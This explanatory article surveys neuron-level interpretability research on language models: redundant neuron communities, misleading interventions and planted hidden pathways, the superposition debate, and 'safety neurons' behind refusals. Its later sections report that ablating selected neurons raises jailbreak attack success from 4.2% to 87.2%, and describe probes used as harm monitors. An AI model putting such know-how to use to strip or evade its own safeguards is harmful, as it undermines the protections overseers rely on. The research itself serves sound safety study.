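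A community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. Setting its neurons to zero had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, which makes them necessary. Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero had to cause a divergence of no more than 0.2, which makes the community sufficient. Setting both groups to zero had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, because otherwise any neurons would seem sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't depend on. In the second and third tests, a few "always on" neurons stayed active because they matter for a large share of all prompts.

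### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without these neurons it is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Removing them caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. When they kept the six plus four always-on neurons and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053. Removing every neuron in those layers except the always-on ones caused a divergence of 3.15, less than removing the six alone. Perhaps the other neurons promote words that don't fit, and the six normally counteract them.

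To find out how the six neurons work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They tried all 64 on/off combinations of the six, keeping the other neurons in these layers switched off, apart from the always-on ones. The table gives the average divergence for some of these combinations.

| Neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
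| Only L14/N11888 and L5/N3846 | 0.07 |
| All except L14/N11888 and L5/N3846 | 0.65 |
| Only L14/N11888 | 0.68 |
| All except L14/N11888, L5/N3846 and L12/N14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The group of neurons is necessary, but no single neuron in it is. L14/N11888 can produce most of the group's effect by itself, but removing it changes little because the others compensate. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them had anything to do with "an". An auditor who masks safety neurons one at a time to see whether a model still refuses harmful requests could make the same mistake.

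Other communities are less redundant. One copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name Delta.exe. Removing just one of its neurons raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model these groups explain

Shilov and colleagues found a community that passed all three tests for 10.3% of new prompts. Their method explains nothing for most of the other 90%, and it explains the 10.3% only partly, because a prompt counts if a community accounts for the contribution of a single layer. Coverage falls to 8.7% if the community must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve.

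Some of this coverage could arise by chance. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the size of each group but changing its members. The shuffled groups still covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Strong firing was also a poor guide to importance in this run. When the researchers chose neurons by activation size alone, coverage was 2.7%, no better than with the shuffled groups.

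A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities into eight classes. The table's last column shows each class's share of the prompts that at least one of these communities explains.

| Class | Example | Communities | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
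| Grammar | A vowel after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishing a split name | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Topic | Football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Addition | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | No clear pattern | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Few communities deal with grammar, but each applies to many prompts. Most of the classes concern the mechanics of text, and only a small share involve facts or calculation. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad. They also note that their method finds common behaviours more easily, so the table may reflect the method more than how the model divides its work. The prompts contained little that would lead a chatbot to refuse or deceive, so the results can't show whether refusal and deception depend on equally small groups.

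The 10.3% isn't an upper limit either. The method analyzes only the last token, so it misses neurons whose effects occur earlier in the prompt. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each level of detail, although a neuron may belong to several. Tigges and colleagues, who measured sparsity in a newer Qwen model, also found that small numbers of neurons account for much of the model's behavior.

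### When an intervention creates an unnatural state

All of these tests put the model into states it might never reach by itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any change to an internal component does this, because the input normally determines all the components together. Changing only one produces a combination that no input would.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for patching. In a simple example, two neurons' joint activations over all natural inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), a pair that never occurs naturally because it is √2 (about 1.41) from the centre, outside the circle. The same thing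 happens eventually with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes, so mean ablation and patching can cause trouble even when each value is normal on its own.

The unnatural part is often harmless because it has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues call it *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. The model may then give the answer the researcher expected, but for a reason unrelated to how it normally works.

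This problem affects tests of necessity and sufficiency differently. If an ablation ruins a prediction, the cause may be the unnatural state rather than the loss of the neurons' information. The "an" experiment included a useful check on this, and removing six random neurons did little. If a prediction survives the removal of tens of thousands of neurons, as it did when the six "an" neurons were kept, general disruption can't explain the result. A hidden pathway still could, but it would have to reproduce the model's usual probabilities on thousands of different prompts.

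In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers could detect them. They designed the pathways to stay inactive on every normal test prompt, then carried out about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which successful interventions had depended on them.

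Measuring how far an intervention pushes the model from its natural states did not expose misleading successes. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

In a better test, Liu and Chen forced each neuron in later layers to stay within the range it shows on normal prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when a planted pathway drove single neurons outside their usual range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, and an improved version still failed in some cases.

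In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, however, Liu and Chen trained an intervention to change the model's choice of verb but prevented it from using the directions that normally carry this information. About 30% of its successes depended on abnormal activity in later layers. Researchers who search for an intervention that works, without checking its effects on later layers, may therefore find one that relies on abnormal activity rather than the model's normal computation.

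## Does a neuron have one job?

Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a neuron, but not whether the neuron also does other things. If most neurons do several unrelated things, a one-line description will be wrong for most of them, and an engineer who deletes a neuron to remove one behaviour will usually damage others. From about 2020, many interpretability researchers came to believe that most neurons do several unrelated things. In October and November 2026, researchers at the AI startup Goodfire and two at Anthropic argued that most neurons do not, and critics soon replied.

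### The case against neurons

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. They found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). They also rated neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which, as Cammarata explains, means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

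A circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019 suggested that mixed neurons serve a purpose and are not simply a fault of training. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and its signal appeared to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise respond to dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it back out. They published the circuit the next year, and it became the standard picture of superposition.

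Anthropic's earlier toy-model work, which Bricken and colleagues summarise, explains why a network might use superposition. The toy network has to squeeze a list of concept values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then rebuild the original:

h = W x

rebuilt x = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction for one concept. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so Wᵀh measures how far h points along each concept's direction. The offset b is also learned.

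With three concepts and two numbers to store them in, the network can space the directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, b is zero. If only the first concept is present, h is (1, 0), and the three measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the network rebuilds the input perfectly. If the first two concepts are present together, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network rebuilds both concepts at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every output is zero.

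Whether sharing reduces the error depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each is present with probability p, independently of the others, sharing gives an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving two concepts a number each and always guessing the average for the third gives an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is 1/3. At p = 0.01, sharing makes the error about 65 times smaller, while at p = 0.5 sharing more than doubles the error. Most concepts in ordinary text have a p far below 1/3, so sharing would seem to reduce a language model's error.

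The first of the two stored numbers responds to all three concepts. It is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others, so no single description of that number would help much. The researcher has to find the three directions instead, since those are the useful units.

Bricken and colleagues tried to find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activations as a weighted sum:

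activations ≈ b + Σ f × d

Here each d is the direction of one feature, f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a fixed offset. There are more features than neurons, so many different sums give the same activations. In the toy example, the three directions add up to zero, so the vector (−0.5, 0.87) can be written as one unit of the second concept, or as two units of the second plus one each of the first and third. Training penalises the total of the f values, which is 1 for the first sum and 4 for the second, so it pushes the autoencoder towards the first.

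"Towards Monosemanticity" describes dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion data points. The researchers chose a fairly weak method on purpose, because a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the network cannot access. The paper takes no position on whether a model is made of such features or they are just a convenient description of it.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

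Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, but superposition is only one possible cause. For example, rotating a pair of neurons by 45 degrees makes both respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have its own neuron.

Bricken and colleagues found a less obvious case when they tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons, in the extreme case only one, could be active at once. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, imagine a model with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. Its input is one of four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different next token. The loss is −ln(probability given to the correct token), averaged over the four.

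If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce language models with only single-meaning neurons.

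So evidence against superposition doesn't necessarily show that neurons have one job. But the example doesn't specify which situations will share a neuron. A and B could be as unrelated as citations and Korean, or as similar as two makes of car. Much of the recent dispute is about which is typical.

### Goodfire's reinterpretation of the image evidence

Cammarata helped build the case against neurons but now thinks he and others misread the evidence. In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he reinterprets the two famous examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he believes the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. He also reports that no later neuron in the car circuit recovers "car" from the combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing anything there. It was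 the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

Losing its best-known example weakens the case for superposition without refuting it. Cammarata's experiments with architecture are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the network with ordinary later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He concludes that the original design made the late layers overflow, and that weak tools made the result look worse than it was.

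He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds. This splitting resembles what Gurnee and colleagues suspected in language models. The result is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts whenever they run out of neurons, since the smallest versions should then have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

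A network's design can also reduce the number of neurons that detect concepts. In *Network Dissection*, batch normalization, another improvement meant to help training, left AlexNet with fewer concept detectors. Even where single neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons, a well-chosen mixture may be better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with *principal components*, the directions along which its activations vary most. The components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this may be another case where an old design makes neurons compare poorly, but a comparison with random mixtures alone would not have shown that the components did better.

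### Related offshoots

For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes a cause he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something similar, then to something similar to that. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would probably call these two unrelated meanings. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they too had come to respond to things similar to what they already detected.

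If that is the usual pattern, a neuron's meanings are not arbitrary, and a researcher who knows one has some chance of guessing the others. But the shared history does little to help someone who wants to use the neuron as an alarm, because the neuron still fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself".

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few things close to it. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, the automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

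The 1.7% is based on how well a simulator could predict activations in GPT-2 XL. The 90% comes from a much newer model and is based on a judgement about whether a pole's activations belong together, so the two percentages don't measure progress on one scale. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the 90% figure higher. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those will have two jobs in all.

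### How the threshold changes the count

Cammarata warns in a note that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts. For instance, Qwen's Titanic neuron responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose the Titanic neuron fires on 1,000 passages, with a maximum activation of 10. Twenty passages about the Titanic exceed 5, eighty about voyages and steam engines fall between 2 and 5, and the other 900, on all sorts of subjects, are below 2. A researcher who keeps everything above half of the maximum sees only passages about the Titanic. One who keeps the strongest 10% sees 100 passages, 80 of which are about something else. One who keeps everything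 may conclude that the neuron has no main job.

Cammarata trusts a neuron's own range of activation more than percentiles, and he advises against using the same threshold for every neuron. He also found an error in the other direction, which made the Titanic neuron look less specific than it is. His tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that some apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". In the smaller samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the mixtures were not arbitrary, counting only strong activations. He treats all these numbers as rough and thinks that why things share a neuron matters more than the score.

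*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside the best models that researchers can explain at under 0.01%. Hilton's figure does not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's, because giving sensible names to 90% of a machine's parts can still leave almost all of its operation unexplained.

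### Testing the strong activations

Tigges and colleagues made the claims about language models easier to check in a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose many small MLPs are called experts. They ran three kinds of test, each of which could have shown that neurons don't work as a unit of analysis.

Tigges and colleagues first removed weak activations. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, lowering the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. So the model depends mostly on activations near the extremes, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range of values. This partly answers the objection that Cammarata's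 count ignores weak activations, because the model seems able to do without most of them on ordinary text.

They then asked how many roles a neuron has. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar connections into *modes*, regardless of how similar the text was. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare "Tornado" mode. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

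Their last tests evaluated descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was easy because the alternative was random text. Suppose a neuron fires only on chess, but its description is "games". If half of the test passages are about chess and the rest are random, with 2% of the random ones about other games, the judge would still be right 99% of the time. The test would therefore hardly penalise a description for being too broad, though it would catch one that is plainly wrong.

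Simulation is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, had a model predict its activations from the description, and put the predictions in its place:

recovery = damage undone by the predicted activations / most damage that could be undone

The average was 73% when the neuron fires strongly. This measure resembles the stricter test that Bills and colleagues had found too expensive to run widely. Unlike a correlation, it depends on what the neuron does for the model. It doesn't cover weaker firing, where the descriptions are also less precise.

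The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons. It also means that even 10 billion tokens do not show a neuron's full range.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They considered three objections: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Their "John" neuron illustrates the first objection. It fires on prompts about a password cracker and about a Gospel, but it adds the same name to both answers.

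They used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, to read output vectors throughout the model. The older *logit lens* multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that this works near the output but often fails in earlier layers. The J-lens instead estimates how a small push along the vector would change the model's present and future outputs, averaged over many contexts. The tokens whose scores rise most indicate what the vector usually contributes.

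In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron always writes the same vector or its reverse, whatever text activates it, so adding one concept at a time doesn't mean it responds to only one kind of text. Shone and Dunlap compare a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on. The "John" neuron, for example, has one vector, but at least two kinds of context switch it on.

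The 1% figure may not cover everything a neuron does. Entropy neurons change how confident the model is, and some other neurons redirect attention. Neither effect is a concept that a list of tokens could name. Reading only the tokens that the vector raises most could also miss a second concept that it adds more weakly, just as looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can miss a second kind of input.

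To address the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds generally, part of the apparent change between layers comes from the tools used to read them. Researchers could then also compare a neuron in layer 8 with one in layer 20 by comparing their output vectors.

For factual recall, the objection was partly right. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits the redundancy that Shilov and colleagues found among the neurons for "an". But the neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Someone could therefore follow several sensible paths to see how a model recalls a fact, such as who wrote a Gospel, but probably wouldn't find one neuron that holds the answer.

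### A smaller share, but more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It held the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary, or *dense*, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

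But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number a model needs on each token still rises steeply with size. The other model families show the same trend.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
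| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Anyone hoping to read everything a model does on one token would thus have more to read in a larger model. Dense models also look much less sparse than the one Goodfire tested, partly because of what Goodfire counted. That model has a *shared expert* that processes every token, which Goodfire left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, up from 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share, but the model still needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

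The router may also make neurons in experts look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the expert's neurons rarely get to fire on anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by a standard clustering algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The model Goodfire tested may be different, because its router depends much less on the token, but inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on it.

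None of this contradicts the claim that a neuron has one job. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with one clear role, or 200 neurons with five roles each. The cleanness in inneratom-ai's title means sparsity, and the study did not test Cammarata's 90% figure, which is left for a later test with labels. Some questions can also be answered without reading all the neurons in use. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to account for subject-verb agreement, because they studied that one behaviour and ignored everything else the model was computing.

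### Ordinary text and rare behaviour

Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers first studied the insides of models partly to anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour, including behaviour nobody has yet seen. An explanation that works on familiar documents may not help much with this. The post proposes that an explanation of what a model will do should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

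An average over ordinary text barely reflects rare behaviour. Suppose removing weak activations ruins a model's predictions on one token in 100,000, such as the tokens that decide whether it refuses a dangerous request, and adds 10 to the loss on each of them. The average loss would rise by 0.0001. From a starting loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.005%, too small to notice within a rise of 2.9%. Similarly, a description that covers 99.9% of a neuron's strong activations could omit the one use an auditor cares about.

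testingthewaters suggests several harder kinds of text. Jailbreaks and malicious prompts are the most obvious for safety. Others are random gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and system prompts and similar documents to which training gives special weight. The list also includes patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A researcher could invent a random process, show the model a series of observations from it and ask for the next one. No neuron can have a ready-made description that mentions that process, so this would test whether descriptions drawn from familiar text still apply when the model does something new.

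This is a gap in the evidence, not a finding that neurons fail on such text. It also applies to sparse autoencoders, the main alternative, because researchers usually train them on general collections of text too. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, a large public collection in which a feature that matters only in jailbreaks may rarely appear. Neurons have a small advantage because the model's own training shaped them, so they exist whether or not a researcher's sample contains the right text, though the researcher still has to find out what they do.

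### Disagreements about facts

The evidence on whether MLP neurons use superposition is mixed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs much more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, 112 times as many neurons write to the stream as it has dimensions. Linsefors argues that if both the stream and the neurons packed concepts together, the small overlaps would add up to too much interference, and doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites researchers at Goodfire, who split a model's parameters into separate working parts and found fewer of these parts than neurons in the MLP layers.

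The toy model is consistent with this view. In its main version, the compressed numbers pass through no activation function, so they are more like the residual stream than like MLP neurons. The experiment therefore shows that a network can benefit from superposition when it has to compress information to fit through a narrow channel, but it is weaker evidence about neurons.

The best direct evidence against neurons having one job comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who found three neurons that each fired on many unrelated phrases but together identified "social security" almost perfectly. Cammarata's reinterpretation of an image network doesn't explain that result. However, the result comes from the early layers of small models without gated neurons. Researchers could help settle the question by repeating the test in a recent model and following the neurons through training to see whether the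 seemingly unrelated phrases are offshoots of one job.

Even if every neuron had one job, reading a model's circuits from its weights would still be hard. Turner and colleagues explain that components sharing a narrow residual stream can have strong connections in the weights that serve no purpose, which they call *interference weights*. For example, a neuron about chess might write a vector that overlaps with what a neuron about tax deadlines reads, because the stream has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. If the two neurons are never active together, the connection does nothing, but no one can tell this from the weights alone. Researchers who trace activity on real text, as Tigges and colleagues do, avoid some of this problem, but their results depend on which text they chose.

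Studying directions in a model's activations instead of neurons does not guarantee units with one job. Sparse autoencoders and many steering methods assume that a direction stands for a concept, and that a longer vector means more of it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. One objection is that he designed these vectors to behave oddly, so they may be weak evidence about the directions a model normally uses. Hewitt replies that nobody has a clear account of which directions are natural.

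### Disagreements about the word "job"

Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the measurements. The cat-and-car neuron has one job if "V shapes" is an acceptable description, and two if descriptions have to name objects. Cammarata notes that the count for a language model depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Bricken and colleagues' raters, who looked for a clear hypothesis, might have judged "iy" and "do it yourself" a failure, but by Cammarata's standard they are one job with an offshoot.

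This stems from the lack of an agreed definition of a feature. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, examines the belief that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. Under one tentative definition, a feature is any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That makes "one feature per neuron" true of large enough networks almost by definition, but it doesn't help us count the features of a neuron in an actual network. If some of what a model computes doesn't divide into separate concepts, a neuron may not have an exact number of jobs.

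The "John" neuron fires on text about password cracking and on text about Bible study, and in both contexts it makes the model more likely to say "John". It has at least two jobs if we count the kinds of text that make it fire, and one if we count what it adds to the output. If a job is a mode in the sense of Tigges and colleagues, the count depends on whether the same neurons drive the "John" neuron, and use its output, in both contexts. Which count matters depends on how the neuron is used. An engineer who used it to detect password cracking would get false alarms from Bible study, but one who wanted to make the model less likely to say "John" could turn it down in both contexts.

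## Neurons behind refusals of harmful requests

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Most researchers who look for the neurons behind these refusals start by comparing activations in two conditions that should differ mainly in safety. Some run the same text through a model before and after safety training, and others give a single model harmful and harmless requests. Both groups then select the neurons whose activations differ most, change those neurons, and see whether the model refuses more or less often.

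Harmful requests contain different words from harmless ones, so comparing the two could select a neuron that responds to explosives but has no effect on refusals. Changing the selected neurons tests whether refusals depend on them. Most of the studies also change an equal number of random neurons, since changing any thousands of neurons could disrupt a model's refusals.

### Neurons that change with safety training

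Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training. They finetuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to act as chatbots, then trained each one further to prefer harmless answers. Their training method only multiplied each MLP neuron's activation by a learned factor, so every neuron kept its original weights. They ran both versions of a model on the same text and gave each neuron a score:

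change score = √(average of (activation before safety training − activation after)²)

The average is over the tokens in the chatbot's answers. If a neuron's activations on three tokens are 1, 2 and 0 before safety training and 1, 5 and 4 after it, the squared differences are 0, 9 and 16. Their average is 25/3, and the score is the square root of that, about 2.9.

Chen's team kept the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, between 2.9% and 5.7% of each model's MLP neurons. They let the chatbot without safety training write answers to harmful requests. At every token, they ran the safety-trained version on the same text and copied its values for the 20,000 neurons into the other model. A separate model rated how harmful each answer was, with lower scores for safer answers. For Llama 2, the average score fell from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained model's −11.8. Copying the same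 number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

Chen and colleagues report that this restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. By their scores, it closed 102% of the gap between the two versions for Llama 2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, it closed between 71% and 82% of the gap.

The experiment tests whether the neurons are sufficient to produce refusals, not whether the safety-trained model would stop refusing without them. It also doesn't show that these neurons detect harmful requests, because their copied values already reflect everything the earlier parts of the safety-trained model computed, including its attention layers.

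The top neurons' output vectors promote words about food, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. However, five training runs with different random seeds produced stable sets of neurons, which overlapped by more than 95%.

About 15,000 of the same neurons changed when the researchers trained the models to be helpful instead of harmless. Copying the helpful model's values for these shared neurons into the harmless model made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. Chen and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the *alignment tax*, the tendency of safety training to make models less useful. Both goals depend on the same neurons but require different values for them. Fixing these neurons at their safest values would therefore probably make a model less helpful.

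Safety neurons can also help predict whether a model's answer will be harmful, so that a system could refuse before the model writes anything. A probe trained on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons from Llama 2, taken at the last token of a request, was right 79.4% of the time on four collections of requests that weren't in its training data. A probe trained on 1,500 random neurons was right 78.8% of the time. The gap was wider with 150 neurons, at 77.8% against 75.0%. Random neurons could not make the model safer, but they were nearly as good for predicting harmful answers, so someone who only wants to build a monitor may not need to find the safety neurons.

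### Neurons in the attention layers

Chen's team looked only at MLP neurons. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also searched the attention layers, counting any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. For each harmful request, they estimated how much removing a given neuron would change a layer's output. They kept the neurons whose effect passed a threshold on every request.

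The selected neurons made up less than 1% of each model's parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of them were in attention layers. The researchers find this plausible because a model must understand a request to recognise a threat in it, and they attribute that understanding mainly to attention.

Their rule doesn't compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could also select neurons the model needs for any text. The ablation results suggest that it mostly did not. Removing the neurons lowered Llama 2's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, only from 48.2 to 47.8. The *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that count as answered, rose from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with 6.0% when the researchers removed random neurons. But they scored the answers by searching for keywords, so an answer that lectured the user without a stock refusal phrase could count as a success.

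Zhao and colleagues then trained only the selected neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. They tested the models with direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 70.8% to 4.5% in a Mistral chat model. In three models without chat training, it fell from nearly 100% to between 5% and 14%. Scores on general exams stayed about the same or rose slightly.

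The main experiments don't include a comparison in which random neurons get the same training, so the 50 examples may explain more of the results than the choice of neurons does. A low attack success rate can also mean that training has damaged the model. When the researchers trained on the examples ten times instead of once, both the attack success rate and the exam score fell to zero. Exam scores also don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

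Finetuning for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals, and Zhao's team suspected that this happens when the training changes neurons that serve both safety and ordinary text. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics raised the attack success rate from 0% to 41%. The rate rose only to 26% when the researchers first strengthened the safety neurons that ordinary text doesn't rely on. They say they couldn't keep it at zero because there were too few such neurons. If so, many safety neurons serve other functions too, as the overlap with helpfulness neurons in Chen's models also suggests.

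### Fifty neurons and the first word

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found a much smaller set by studying a narrower behaviour. A chatbot usually shows with its first word whether it will refuse. Refusals tend to start with "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". The researchers measured refusal by the *gap* between the model's average score for refusing first words and its average score for compliant ones. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much each one contributes to changes in this gap:

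importance = coupling × change in activation

The *coupling*, which depends only on the weights, is how strongly the neuron's output vector favours first words that refuse a request over ones that comply. The change in activation is the difference between the neuron's values on a harmful request and on an altered version of it.

If a neuron has a coupling of 0.4 and its activation falls from 3 to 1 when the researchers alter the request, its importance is 0.4 × (−2), or −0.8. A neuron with a coupling of 0.01 has an importance of only 0.1 even if its activation rises by 10, because it hardly affects the first word. A neuron with a coupling of 1.5 has an importance of zero if its activation doesn't change. The researchers rank neurons by the absolute value of their importance.

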